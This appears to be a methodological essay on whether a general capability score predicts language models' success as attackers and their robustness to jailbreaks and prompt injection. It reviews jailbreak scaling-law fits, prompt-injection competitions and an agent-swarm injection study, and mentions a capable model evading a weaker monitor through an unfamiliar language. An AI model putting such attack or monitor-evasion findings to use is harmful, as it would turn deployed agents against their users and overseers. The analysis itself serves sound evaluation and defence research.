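A general factor can explain the correlations in two senses. It explains them statistically if one number reproduces most of them, and causally only if it corresponds to something that makes people or models do well. Kovacs and Conway accept g as a statistical explanation but reject it as a causal one.

Psychologists call the causal view reflective, because in this view test results reflect something that exists whether or not anyone measures it. Kovacs and Conway cite an argument by the psychologist Denny Borsboom and colleagues that such a model makes sense only if the factor is real. The alternative is a formative measure, which researchers construct from the results. Kovacs and Conway give the example of socioeconomic status, which combines income, education and social position. Nobody has a high income because of their socioeconomic status. If g is like this,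 a high g is a result of doing well on tests and can't be the reason for it.

Shalizi's main objection to the causal view is that, as a matter of algebra, a general factor appears whenever tests correlate positively. He generated random tables of positive correlations for five imaginary tests, and one factor described 47% of the variance on average. The choice of tests can increase this share. In one of his tables, dropping the test that fitted worst raised it from 56% to 68%. Psychologists who keep only the tests that correlate with existing ones will therefore find a stronger general factor, whatever causes the correlations.

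One reply is that g predicts outcomes other than test scores. An article in *The Psychologist* describes differences in intelligence as important predictors of life outcomes, and notes that about half the variance in intelligence is stable from age 11 to about 80. Shalizi grants that IQ has some predictive power but denies that this shows a common cause. A score that combined IQ, physical fitness and good looks might predict success in life better than IQ alone, but nobody would call it a single ability. This seems right, and it means that a general capability score could help predict attacks even if no general ability exists.

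Defenders of g also point out that different sets of tests give the same g. *Still just 1 g* (2008) describes an earlier study in which one group of people took three test batteries, and the three g factors correlated perfectly. It then replicates the finding with five batteries. This is good evidence that g doesn't depend on the choice of tests, as long as the batteries are varied enough. It is weaker evidence for a single cause, because Thomson's model gives the same result. If two batteries have ten tests each, and every test draws on a random half of the same 100 elements, the batteries' total scores correlate at about 0.91. The two general factors would correlate almost perfectly, because factor analysis also removes the variance unique to each test.

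A LessWrong post, also called *g, a statistical myth*, makes the fairer complaint that Shalizi's essay would be more convincing if it offered a credible rival theory that fitted the data and contained nothing like g. Mutualism and process overlap are better candidates than thousands of independent abilities. Their supporters have shown in simulations that they could produce the observed correlations, but this doesn't show that they do.

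### Why language models' skills might rise together

Size is a general cause of language models' performance that researchers can measure without a benchmark. Ilić and Gignac found a correlation of 0.54 between a model's number of parameters and its score on their general factor, so size accounted for a little under a third of the variance in that score. They also cite an experiment with Google's PaLM 2 that varied the model's size from 3.86 to 16.1 billion parameters. Performance on 27 benchmarks increased with size, though not at the same rate on all of them. Because the researchers changed the size themselves, this is better evidence of causation than any correlation among finished models.

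A larger model may be more capable because it reasons better in general, as Spearman's account would suggest, or because it has learned more of the separate things in its training data. In the second case, size would improve attacks only to the extent that the data taught skills that attacks use.

Models also learn from much of the same internet text. Some of it teaches several skills at once, and those skills would then share elements in Thomson's sense. For example, an explanation of how a login system works helps both people who build one and people who want to break in. Krakauer treats shared training data as a merely statistical source of correlation, and contrasts it with a shared mechanism such as the architecture that most language models use. This distinction isn't very clear, since what a model learns from shared data can become a mechanism it uses on many tasks.

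Ilić and Gignac leave open whether their general factor measures intelligence or achievement. A model that had studied each subject separately would do well on all of them, as would an intelligent one, and only new kinds of problems could distinguish the two.

The first component explained 66% of the variance in Ilić and Gignac's data, compared with the usual 40% to 50% in people. This doesn't necessarily mean that models have a stronger general ability. People get tired and distracted and usually take shorter tests, so their scores contain more noise, which lowers the correlations. A typical correlation between human tests is about 0.47. If each test has a reliability of 0.78, roughly what Ilić and Gignac consider usual in practice, the correlation without the noise would be 0.60, about halfway to the 0.73 they found for models.

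### The deep and contingent worlds

Benchmark scores could correlate because models have a single general ability, or because developers work on every domain at once. Epoch AI's analysis of benchmark scores and "Claudiness" describes an extreme version of each explanation. In the "deep" world, developers can only raise the one underlying ability, and raising it makes a model better at everything. In the "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, and each takes separate work to improve. Developers pay for that work because customers want models that can do many things.

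Some AI systems have been good at only one task, while others have been good at many. AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind system that beat the best human go players, could only play go. Early language models learned only to predict the next word in ordinary web text, but they overtook specialised systems on many language tasks.

Benchmark scores look much the same in both worlds, but Epoch AI leans slightly towards the contingent one, partly because of the Claudiness pattern. It sees stronger evidence in developers' heavy spending on specialised training data, such as practice environments for particular industries. Developers would have less reason to spend this way if one ability governed everything. But specialised practice might also improve unrelated skills, so the spending isn't conclusive either.

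Epoch AI suggests testing models on an unusual task that their developers haven't prepared them for, and checking whether the general score predicts the results. Such a task is hard to find because outsiders don't know what the developers used in training. Attacks may not qualify, even though developers train models to refuse many of them, because finding a security flaw is also part of ordinary software work. Even a model whose developer never trained it to attack may have had plenty of relevant practice.

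### What happens when one skill changes

The rival accounts can fit the same table of scores but often predict different results when someone changes one skill. A developer can check these predictions by taking two copies of a language model, training one on a new skill, and testing both on everything else. Researchers can't run this comparison on people because they can't retrain a person from birth.

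On Spearman's account, the effect of training a model on mathematics depends on which factor the training improves. If it raises g by one standard deviation, scores should rise by 0.8 standard deviations on a test with a loading of 0.8 and by 0.5 on a test with a loading of 0.5. If it improves only the factor specific to mathematics, scores on other tests should not change. A narrow gain is therefore compatible with g, but it would be evidence against Epoch AI's deep world, where narrow gains are impossible.

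On Thomson's account, training on one subject improves other skills to the extent that they share the elements it improved. In the example with 100 elements, improving ten of the 50 that mathematics uses would improve about five of the 50 that hacking uses, so hacking would gain about half as much. Training on biology would most benefit a different set of skills. If there is one general cause, scores on the same tests should rise most whenever training raises it, whatever the subject. Comparing several kinds of training could therefore distinguish the two accounts, though a single experiment probably couldn't.

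Removing a skill works similarly. In the same example, hacking uses about 25 elements that mathematics doesn't. Deleting just those would remove half of what hacking depends on and leave mathematics untouched. But a third skill, such as office work, would lose about 12 or 13 elements, a quarter of those it uses. On this account, a developer who checked only mathematics could wrongly conclude that the removal hadn't harmed any other skill.

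Under mutualism, in which abilities help each other grow, the effect of removing an ability depends on when that happens. With 16 abilities and the settings that van der Maas and colleagues used, each ability settles at about 12 on the model's scale. Raising one ability's limit by 1 eventually raises that ability by 1.14 and each of the others by 0.19. If one ability is missing from the start, the other 15 settle at about 10. If someone deletes it after learning has finished, the others can stay at 12, because they have already finished growing. Leaving hacking out of an AI model's training could therefore make the AI slightly worse at programming, even if removing the skill from the finished model would not.

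We can't tell from an ability's high loading on g whether training it would improve other abilities. Van der Maas and colleagues simulated one ability that strongly helped all the others, and then one that all the others strongly helped. Each had the highest loading in its group. Training the first would improve nearly all the others, but training the second would improve little else. They offer this as a reason training people's working memory might not raise their general intelligence, even though the two correlate strongly.

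With a bottleneck, the benefit of training a skill depends on whether something else is limiting the model. Suppose a model stays on track through 50% of long hacking tasks and solves 60% of those, for an overall success rate of 30%. If hacking training let it solve 90% of the tasks it stays on track for, its overall rate would rise to 45%. If it stayed on track 95% of the time, the same training would raise its overall rate from 57% to about 86%. Training it to stay on track would also improve its performance on long tasks unrelated to hacking. In the contingent world, by contrast, training one skill doesn't help another.

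These differences matter for forecasts. Suppose attack success has risen with the Epoch Capabilities Index so far, and a new model scores ten points higher than the last. In the deep world, an evaluator could expect attacks to improve as they did before. In the contingent world, the evaluator would have to find out which skills had improved. If those were video and advanced mathematics, the model might be no better at attacking. A developer could also make a model much better at attacking without raising its general score much.

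If skills rise together mostly for contingent reasons, such as developers being able to afford work on all of them, then longer-range forecasts also depend on money. If investment slowed and developers had to choose, those skills might stop improving together. A formula fitted when money was plentiful would then overestimate progress in the skills developers dropped and underestimate it in the ones they kept, and attack skills could be in either group.

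### Why models are a poor sample

Most of these statistical methods assume that test-takers are independent. Language models often aren't, because developers build many of them by retraining an existing model. If the original is good at both mathematics and coding, the retrained versions probably will be too, and a factor analysis will count each of them as independent evidence that the two skills go together.

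Ilić and Gignac started with 3,862 models and kept 591, because many of the others were near-copies. In the last step, they removed models with similar names and the same number of parameters. This is only a rough way to remove related models, since two descendants of the same model could both remain if their names differed enough. The results were much the same in larger samples of 1,599 and 2,415 models, which is somewhat reassuring, but those samples also contained related models.

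Survey researchers use a formula to estimate how much relatedness reduces the effective size of a sample. By that formula, 600 models in 20 families of 30, with scores correlated at 0.9 within each family, give only as much information about an average as 600/(1 + 29 × 0.9), or about 22, independent models. Thomson calculated that it would take more than a thousand people to distinguish his table, which had no general factor, from a similar one with a general factor, and there are far fewer independently developed language models than that.

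A small sample weakens explanations of the general score more than it weakens the score itself. Krakauer left out each of his 19 models in turn and recalculated the first component. Dropping DeepSeek V3 changed the component most, rotating it by only 5.6 degrees. The general scores would therefore hardly have changed, though this shows only that the summary is stable.

Developers also optimise their models for the main benchmarks, Krakauer points out, and the people who design new benchmarks know what current models can do. Psychological testing has no real equivalent of this loop. Epoch AI suspects that the set of well-known benchmarks is also biased, because benchmarks attract more attention when the best models do badly on them. This gives developers a reason to work on those tasks, and scores on them then rise along with scores on other benchmarks.

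## How to tell a general factor from a specific skill as a predictor

If models with high general capability scores are also better attackers, the reason may be general ability or a narrower skill that the score stands in for, such as writing working code. In either case, the general score and a test of the narrower skill will both correlate with attack success and with each other. To separate them, researchers need to know how much each score improves predictions of attack success when the other is already included.

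### What one predictor adds to another

Incremental validity is the predictive accuracy that a measure adds when researchers already have another one. Two predictors together explain this share of the variance in an outcome:

R² = (r₁² + r₂² − 2r₁r₂r₁₂)/(1 − r₁₂²)

Here r₁ and r₂ are the predictors' correlations with the outcome, and r₁₂ is their correlation with each other. The second predictor's incremental validity is R² − r₁².

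In an invented example with 22 models, a general score correlates at 0.90 with attack success, a test of one specific skill correlates at 0.92, and the two predictors correlate at 0.95 with each other. Using both gives an R² of 0.853. The general score alone gives 0.810, so adding the specific test raises R² by 0.043. The specific test alone gives 0.846, so adding the general score raises it by only 0.007. If attack success rates have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, the typical error is 8.7 points with the general score, 7.8 with the specific test and 7.7 with both. An evaluator who had the specific test could therefore drop the general score and predict attack success almost as accurately.

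This assumes that the correlations are exact, but they are estimates from 22 models. After subtracting what the general score predicts of each, the correlation between the specific test and attack success is 0.48, with a 95% interval from roughly 0.06 to 0.75. The general score's partial correlation with attack success, calculated the same way by controlling for the specific test, is 0.21, with an interval from −0.24 to 0.59. The specific test therefore probably adds something to the prediction, but it could be very little, and 22 models are too few to tell which predictor is better. The intervals also assume that the models are independent. If the models were so closely related that they provided only as much information as 12 independent ones, the interval for the specific test would widen to between −0.17 and 0.84, which includes zero.

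A second test can noticeably improve predictions without measuring a specific skill. Suppose attack success depends only on one general ability, and that the general score, the "specific" test and attack success each correlate at 0.95 with that ability. They then correlate at about 0.90 with one another. The general score explains 81% of the variance in attack success, and adding the other test raises this to 86%. That is almost the same gain as in the first example, but here it arises only because two noisy measures of an ability are better than one. A researcher can check for this by replacing the specific test with a test of something attackers shouldn't need, such as knowledge of art history. If that adds as much as the specific test did, the gain probably comes from reducing noise.

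Kearns describes a related requirement from psychology called discriminant validity. Two mathematics tests should correlate more strongly with each other than either does with a history trivia test. Otherwise there is little reason to think they measure mathematical ability in particular. Likewise, two hacking tests should correlate more strongly with each other than either does with a test of an unrelated skill.

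### The same question about people at work

Psychologists who study hiring have argued for decades about whether specific abilities, such as verbal or spatial skill, predict job performance better than general intelligence, or g. Ree, Earles and Teachout answered in the title of their 1994 paper, "Predicting job performance: Not much more than g". According to Murphy (2017), in *What Can We Learn from “Not Much More than g”?*, such studies rarely found that a specific ability improved predictions much after accounting for g. Schmidt and Hunter's 1998 summary of 85 years of research reinforced this view. It put the correlation between g and job performance at 0.51 and rated other selection methods by how much they improved predictions based on g.

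Kell and Lang (2017), in *Specific Abilities in the Workplace*, note that researchers usually entered the general factor, g, into the calculation first, so g was credited with any predictive power it shared with the specific abilities. They review an analysis of a German intelligence test in which g explained 19% of the variance in job performance and the specific abilities added only 4.4%. When the same researchers used relative importance analysis, which doesn't give g priority, verbal comprehension ranked above g. The results of the two methods differed even more for a foreign-language course for military personnel. A language aptitude test added nothing to predictions of course performance beyond g and other ability scores, but it was the best predictor in the relative importance analysis.

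One version of relative importance analysis averages what a predictor explains by itself and what it adds when it is entered last. In the invented example, this gives the general score 0.41 and the specific test 0.44 of the total 0.85. This divides the credit reasonably, but it doesn't make any prediction more accurate. Kell and Lang consider both methods legitimate, and suggest entering g first if an employer already measures it. Evaluators of AI models are usually in that position, because benchmark scores come out before anyone has run an attack test. They need to know how much the attack test would add.

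A more serious problem with the early studies is that they were unlikely to find that specific abilities improve prediction. Nye, Ma and Wee (2022) note in *Cognitive Ability and Job Performance* that the tests mostly covered verbal, quantitative and spatial abilities, which all correlate strongly with g. A test that largely repeats the general score can add little to its predictions. In the invented example, the specific test would add 0.11 instead of 0.04 if it correlated with the general score at 0.80 instead of 0.95.

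Nye and colleagues pooled 896 correlations from 201 samples, including some for abilities less tied to g, such as processing speed. Adding narrow abilities to g raised R² by 0.16 for performance of job tasks, 0.33 for performance in training and 0.09 for voluntary contributions such as helping colleagues. These gains look too large, because the team had to combine correlations from different studies and the weight on g turned negative once the narrow abilities were in the equation. A negative weight would mean that, of two employees with the same narrow abilities, the more intelligent one does worse. A form of regression designed for overlapping predictors brought the weight back to nearly zero. An earlier study of Navy pilots, which didn't have to combine data from different studies, found smaller but still useful gains of 0.08 to 0.10 for training performance.

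Research on jobs gives mixed evidence on whether a test of a specific skill, such as hacking, should predict performance in that skill better than a general score does. Nye and colleagues found that narrow abilities predicted performance no better in jobs that specifically required them, but Murphy cites a review in which well-matched predictors did better when the outcome was also specific. Much of the job research measured overall performance, which favours the general factor because a whole job draws on many abilities. Breaking into a server is a much narrower outcome, so the job research may understate how much a specific test can add when predicting attacks. But if general scores correlate with attack success at about 0.90, rather than the 0.3 to 0.5 typical of jobs, a specific test has much less left to explain.

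### Predicting within a narrow range

Psychologists also disagree about how well g itself predicts job performance, and the reason matters for frontier models, the most capable ones at any given time. Employers learn how their employees perform, but not how the applicants they rejected would have done. If they hired only people with high scores, employees' scores are closer together than applicants' scores, which lowers the correlation with performance. This is called range restriction. When employers selected on the score itself, the standard correction is

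corrected r = rU/√(1 + r²(U² − 1))

where U is the standard deviation of applicants' scores divided by that of employees' scores. The result depends heavily on U. Nye and colleagues found that employees' scores spread 89% as widely as those of the wider population on average, while older meta-analyses had assumed about 65%. The first figure would correct a correlation of 0.31 to 0.34, and the second would correct it to 0.45.

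In *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023) summarise their 2022 argument that researchers had been applying these corrections wrongly. Many of the original studies tested people already in the job, and employers often hadn't used the test to hire them. The team therefore recommended no correction for such studies unless there was credible evidence about the range. *Exploring the Relationship between Cognitive Ability Tilt and Job Performance* gives the current estimate for g as 0.24 before corrections and 0.31 after the remaining ones. Schmidt and Hunter's estimate was 0.51, so the variance explained falls from 26% to 10%.

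*Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale Behind Their Recommendation* (Oh, Le and Roth, 2023) challenged the reasoning for leaving out the correction. Another critic objected that the revision didn't account for job complexity. The dispute is still open, and it shows how much a headline correlation can depend on assumptions about people whose work nobody observed.

Correcting the correlation upwards makes sense for an employer, who wants to choose among all applicants. An evaluator ranking frontier models needs to correct it downwards, because a correlation across many years of models covers too wide a range of capability.

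Suppose the evaluator in the invented example looks only at models whose general scores are spread a third as widely. The general score's correlation with attack success drops to the 0.57 mentioned earlier. The specific test's correlation falls from 0.92 to 0.68, but the test adds 0.15 to R² instead of 0.04. The typical error from the general score is still 8.7 points, but attack success among these models has a standard deviation of only 10.6 points, so the score is not much better than guessing the average. "Not much more than general capability" could therefore be true across all models but false among frontier ones, even if attacking depends on each skill in the same way in both groups.

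A correlation near zero among a handful of frontier models is also poor evidence that general capability is irrelevant to attacks, because the models may all have enough of it. Kearns adds that companies may release only the models that do well in internal tests, which can narrow the range of capability before outsiders measure anything.

### Trends within and between families

*Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026), which tested 41 models from five families, uses "family" to mean models from the same provider. Models in a family usually share training methods but may differ in size or in whether the provider trained them to follow instructions.

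A general capability score can correlate with attack success across model families but not within them. Suppose one developer's three models score 130, 135 and 140 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and each succeeds in 20% of attacks. Another developer's models score 145, 150 and 155, and each succeeds in 40%. The correlation across all six models is 0.88, but within each family, models with higher scores do no better. The difference between the families may exist only because the second developer trained its models on more security material.

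The correlation can also be stronger within families than across them. If one model family scores 130, 140 and 150, another scores 150, 160 and 170, and both have success rates of 30%, 40% and 50%, the correlation is perfect within each family but only 0.63 across all six models. A developer forecasting its own next model should care most about the trend within its family. An outside evaluator assessing a new company's first model has only the trend between families to use.

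Kearns describes a 2024 method by Ruan and colleagues that handles the two trends separately. Each model family has its own line relating capability to the logarithm of training compute. Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.1 405B, for example, are on the same line even though the second is about 50 times as large. All families then share one curve relating capability to task performance. Ruan and colleagues fitted the curves to weaker models and used them to predict how stronger ones would do on complex tasks. The predictions were better than those based on training compute or model size. To use the method for attacks, researchers would have to assume that families with the same capability attack equally well, which is in doubt. They could test that assumption by giving each family its own starting level in the formula and checking whether the predictions improve.

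### Whether a score means the same thing for every model

Comparisons between model families also depend on measurement invariance, the condition that a given score means the same level of ability in every group. Psychologists check for it when they suspect that a test is biased, for instance against non-native speakers of its language. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) argues against assuming that it holds between language models, because developers fine-tune them to different degrees and on different data. It accepts that a leaderboard can still show which model does best on a given set of questions. But a formula that predicts attacks from scores requires a score to mean the same thing for every model.

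Suppose practice on exam-style questions adds five points to one model family's MMLU-Pro scores without teaching the models anything else. A model from that family that scores 70% knows only as much as a model from another family that scores 65%, so a formula fitted to the other family will overestimate how dangerous it is as an attacker. If the practice helped only on some kinds of question, a researcher could detect the problem by comparing the answers of models from both families that have the same total score. If it helped equally on all kinds, this comparison would find nothing, and the researcher would need new questions in a different format.

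When two model families have the same general scores but different attack success, the more successful one may have more skill specific to attacking, or its scores may understate its general ability. Attack results alone aren't enough to distinguish these two explanations.

### Tests that an attack study should pass

A study that reports a strong correlation between general capability and attack success has made a good start. To show that the general score is a useful predictor, and that general ability is the reason, it should also pass these tests:

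1. New models. The researchers should fit the formula on older models and predict the attack results of newer ones, including at least one family they left out entirely. They should report the error in percentage points, next to the error from simply guessing the average.
2. A narrow capability range. The general score should still predict attack success among models that an evaluator might really have to choose between, for example those within ten points of one another on the Epoch Capabilities Index.
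3. Control for release date. If general scores and attack success correlate at 0.90 with each other and both correlate at 0.85 with release date, their partial correlation is 0.64. If both correlate at 0.95 with release date, practically nothing is left.
4. Comparison with a specific predictor. The researchers should report what the general score adds to a test of a relevant skill, and what that test adds to the general score, with intervals for both. They should also try an irrelevant test, to see how much of any gain comes from reducing noise.
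5. An intervention. Someone has to change one skill in a copy of a model and measure attack success again, because the other four tests can't show which ability the attacks depend on.

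## Whether the capability gap is the right variable

Panfilov and colleagues summarised the results of their jailbreaking study in a scaling law, a formula that predicts the attack success rate (ASR) from the capability gap between attacker and target. The formula is logit(ASR) = k(a − t) + b, where a and t are the attacker's and the target's MMLU-Pro scores in logits, a − t is the capability gap, k is the slope and b is the intercept. Each target has its own line. The team first posted the study in May 2025 as *Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming*, and changed "Laws" to "Trends" in the title for the version that appeared at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026.

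By using the gap, the law assumes that greater capability makes a model a better attacker and, by exactly the same amount, harder to attack. The evidence for the first assumption is fairly good. The evidence for the second is much weaker, and the way the team fitted its lines can't test it.

### What a fit to one target can show

For any one target, t is a constant, so the formula can be rearranged as ka + (b − kt). This is a straight line in the attacker's score alone, with the same slope, predictions and R². Subtracting the target's score only shifts the points horizontally, so subtracting any other constant, such as the target's release year, would fit equally well.

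Researchers can test whether the capability gap is the right variable only by comparing targets. The intercept is the predicted result, in logits, for an attacker as capable as its target. If the gap is what matters, the intercept should be about the same for every target. In the study, the intercepts range from −4.15 to +2.98, which correspond to predicted success on 1.6% and 95% of goals.

At the slope of 1.73 that the team used for its forecasts, a difference of 7.13 logits between intercepts is equivalent to a capability gap of 4.1 logits. That is about the distance on MMLU-Pro between random guessing and a score of 89%.

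Some of the spread in the intercepts is probably an artefact. The strongest targets score higher than every attacker, so their intercepts are extrapolated to a gap of zero, where there are no observations. If a target is 2 logits above the average attacker, an error of 0.5 in the slope moves the intercept by 1 logit. But only very large slope errors could produce most of a seven-logit spread.

The benchmark scores are another problem, because the team scored open models without letting them reason step by step but took closed models' scores from the testing company Vals AI or from the developers' own documents. If a closed model has a listed score of 75% but would have got 60% under the conditions used for the open ones, its intercept would be too high by 1.2 logits. The slope and R² would not change, so a good fit cannot rule out this error.

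### The Qwen models

Comparing targets from one developer removes some of the differences between them. Alibaba's Qwen models come in several sizes, and the fitted lines for the largest and smallest targets give these success rates (B stands for billions of parameters):

| Attacker | Against Qwen 72B | Against Qwen 0.5B |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 72B | about 94% | about 97% |
| Qwen 1.5B | about 52% | about 90% |

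Both attackers do better against the weaker target, as the law predicts. The difference is three percentage points for the large attacker, or one or two goals out of 50, and 38 points for the small attacker. In logits, the differences are 0.7 and 2.1. If success depended only on the capability gap, with the same slope throughout, the two logit differences would be equal.

This could just be a ceiling effect, because with 25 tries per goal a strong attacker succeeds close to 100% of the time against almost any target. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) uses a simple model in which every try has the same independent chance of success. Running that model backwards gives the large attacker a chance per try of 11% against the 72B target and 13% against the 0.5B target, and the small attacker 3% and 9%. The small attacker's chance is therefore three times as high against the easier target,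 while the large attacker's is only about 1.2 times as high. These figures are rough because real tries aren't independent and some goals are harder than others, but a ceiling doesn't seem to fully explain the results.

The table also shows how far a single target can differ from the one general line that the team used for its forecasts. The 72B attacker is a retrained copy of the 72B target, so the capability gap between them should be close to zero. At that gap, the team's forecasting intercept of −0.79 predicts a success rate of 31%, while the line for this target predicts 94%.

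### Safety training

Panfilov and colleagues answer that developers give their models different safety training, so equally capable targets can differ in how hard they are to jailbreak. This is surely right. Four early Llama models from Meta, for example, were much harder to jailbreak than their capability would suggest.

But this answer makes the law much less useful for prediction. If safety training determines where a target's line sits, the law has an unknown parameter for every new target, and the obvious way to measure it is to attack the target. A developer therefore can't use its next model's MMLU-Pro score to predict how well the model will withstand attacks.

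Researchers can also test the law on results held out from the fitting. How much such a test supports the gap depends on whether the attacker or the target is new. Predicting how a new attacker will do against a familiar target is easier because the target's intercept is already known, and the attacker's score alone would again do equally well. For a new target, the forecaster has to borrow an intercept from other models. For the most robust target in the study, a borrowed intercept of −0.79 would predict that an equally capable attacker succeeds on 31% of goals, while the target's own line gives 1.6%.

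For an evaluator, the Llama models may be the most informative targets in the study, because they were weak but still hard to jailbreak. The law looks tidier if they are excluded as outliers, but it cannot predict that resistance from a model's general score.

### Where the lines fit badly

The fits are poorest for OpenAI's o3, o3-mini and o4-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, with R² between 0.29 and 0.47. These targets are among the most important because they reason at length before answering, which makes them more like today's frontier models than the older targets are. At an R² of 0.29, the typical error of a forecast based on capability is 84% as large as that of a forecast that always guesses the average. With 22 attackers, the 95% interval around that R² runs from about 0.02 to 0.61.

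Capability may still matter even if the fit is poor. If a target is so robust that attackers rarely succeed, luck has a large effect on the logit. Errors by the judge also add up over repeated tries. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* gives the chance of at least one false success in K failed tries as 1 − (1 − f)ᴷ, where f is the chance that the judge wrongly passes a failure. If f is 1%, an attacker that never succeeds would appear to succeed on 22% of goals within 25 tries.

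Each fit also includes a "dummy attacker" with an MMLU-Pro score of 0.11, roughly what a model would get by guessing. Points at the end of a range affect the slope more than points in the middle, so each slope depends partly on an attacker that isn't one of the 22 real ones.

The choice of attackers is a more basic limitation. They range from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, a factor of 144, and almost any skill improves over a range that wide. MMLU-Pro scores would then predict attack success even if attacking depended on something else that also increases with model size. Separating these two explanations would require attackers of similar size but different scores.

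### Psychology against mathematics

Panfilov and colleagues found that attack success correlated more strongly with scores on the social-science subjects in MMLU-Pro, such as psychology, than with scores on science and mathematics. They conclude that developers should measure and control their models' persuasive and manipulative abilities. The idea is plausible, since in this kind of jailbreak one model tries to talk another into something.

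It is hard to tell whether psychology or mathematics scores better predict attack success, because the two correlate at about 0.90 across the 22 attackers. Suppose psychology correlates at 0.90 with attack success and mathematics at 0.85. If the two were equally good predictors, a difference at least that large would still appear about 27% of the time (by Williams's test, which compares two correlations that share a variable). If mathematics correlated at 0.80, the figure would be about 4%. So psychology needs a lead of roughly 0.1 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation.

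Even that is generous, because many of the attackers are different sizes of the same model. If they gave only as much information as 12 independent attackers, a lead of 0.1 would turn up by chance about 16% of the time. MMLU-Pro also has 14 subjects, and the best of 14 similar predictors will usually look better than it is. Comparing the social sciences as a group with the sciences as a group avoids some of this selection bias, but the attackers are still related.

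The scoring method may also explain the result. The team scored the attackers without step-by-step reasoning, which lowers scores most on questions that need calculation. Small models would then be guessing at much of the mathematics, and their scores would cluster near 10% whatever their real ability. Psychology questions depend more on recall, so scores on them would still differ with ability. Rescoring the same 22 attackers with reasoning allowed would be an easy way to test this.

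Even if the lead remained after that, it would be a lead for exam knowledge of psychology, not for skill at persuasion. To show that persuasion matters, researchers would need to test it directly and find that adding the results to the general score improves predictions of attack success.

### What happens when the attackers are people

Contests in which people attack many different models can be used to test the neglected half of the law, the effect of the target's capability. The attackers' capability stays roughly the same from one target to the next, so the gap varies only with the target. If the gap matters, more capable targets should be clearly harder to attack.

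*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a competition run by the AI security company Gray Swan. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts at prompt injection through emails, code, web pages and other material. An attempt usually succeeded only if the agent carried out a harmful action and gave the user no sign of it. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

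Across the 13 targets, attack success correlated at −0.31 with scores on GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science exam. The law predicts a negative correlation, but this one was not statistically significant (p = 0.3). With so few targets, the 95% interval runs from about −0.74 to 0.29, so the data don't rule out a fairly strong effect of capability. The exam scores may also overstate how capable some targets were when attacked, because the organisers switched off step-by-step reasoning for most of them.

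Individual comparisons show more clearly that the link between capability and robustness is weak. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Moonshot's Kimi K2 both score around 85% on GPQA Diamond, yet attackers succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. Within a family, more capable models did seem more robust. Among Anthropic's models, the rate fell from 1.3% for Haiku 4.5, the least capable, to 1.0% for Sonnet 4.5 and 0.5% for Opus 4.5, the most capable. But a developer may also put more safety work into its flagship, and three models are too few to tell which explanation is right. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a model's family and training recipe matter more than its raw capability.

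An earlier Gray Swan competition produced almost the same result. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) compared GPQA scores with resistance to attack in that competition's data and found an R² of 0.097, which is also a correlation of about 0.31 in magnitude. The institute adds that a more capable system can even be easier to attack, for instance if it understands a language that the weaker model monitoring it does not.

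The developer's effort did make a difference. The institute's experts needed 10 minutes to find a jailbreak that worked across many biological misuse requests on one system, and more than seven hours on another released six months later. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on the institute's testing, describes a model that took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. The model's general score was the same in both cases, so capability can't explain the difference. Davies attributes it to developers' investment in defending the narrow category of biological misuse.

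These tests covered whole systems, including any separate monitors, and measured expert hours rather than success within 25 tries. Still, they suggest that the formula needs to measure the target's robustness, and that general capability is a poor substitute. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) studies games between models of unequal general rating. It gives each model a separate rating for each side of the game, so general ability can help one side more than the other.

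### Google DeepMind's test with stronger attackers

*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, Google DeepMind, November 2026) provides the best recent evidence on both sides of the formula. The researchers built 100 scenarios in which an AI agent works on a user's task and reads a planted instruction to do something unrelated, such as logging a blood pressure reading while booking a tutoring session. They usually made the unrelated action harmless, because a model might refuse a harmful action because the action is harmful, even if the planted instruction had misled it.

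Sixteen copies of the attacking model worked on each scenario, in eight teams of two. They could test up to 320 attempts in all and share notes on what they had learned. The study reports how often the target resisted the first 150 attempts. Subtracting those figures from 100 gives the attack success rates, in percent:

| Target | Gemini 3.6 Flash attacking | Gemini 3.7 Flash attacking | Gemini 3.8 Flash attacking | Gemini 4 Argon attacking |
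|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 83 | 87 | 89 | 97 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 21 | 18 | 30 | 69 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 24 | 23 | 27 | 66 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0 | 0 | 0 | 13 |
| Kimi K3 | 91 | 91 | 93 | 95 |
| GLM-5.3 | 92 | 93 | 93 | 99 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 94 | 93 | 97 | 99 |

The law holds up well on the attacker's side. Argon, the most capable attacker, did best against every target, with an average success rate of 77% compared with 58% for Gemini 3.6 Flash. Replacing 3.6 Flash with Argon multiplied the odds of success by between six and nine for five of the targets, which ranged from the most fragile to the fairly robust. This roughly fits the law, which assumes a constant step in logits and therefore a constant multiple of the odds. For Kimi K3 the multiple was only about two, and for Argon as a target it can't be calculated because 3.6 Flash never succeeded. The three Flash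 models hardly differed as attackers, and 3.7 was no better on average than 3.6. Kurakin and colleagues rank the Gemini attackers by capability but don't give general scores, so the size of each step in capability is unknown.

The capability gap accounts for differences between targets much less well than for differences between attackers. When a model attacks itself, the gap is zero on any benchmark, so a law based on the gap with one shared intercept would predict the same success rate for all four Gemini models. The actual rates were 83%, 18%, 27% and 13%. This comparison avoids two of the problems with the jailbreaking study's intercepts, which relied on extrapolation and on benchmark scores from different sources.

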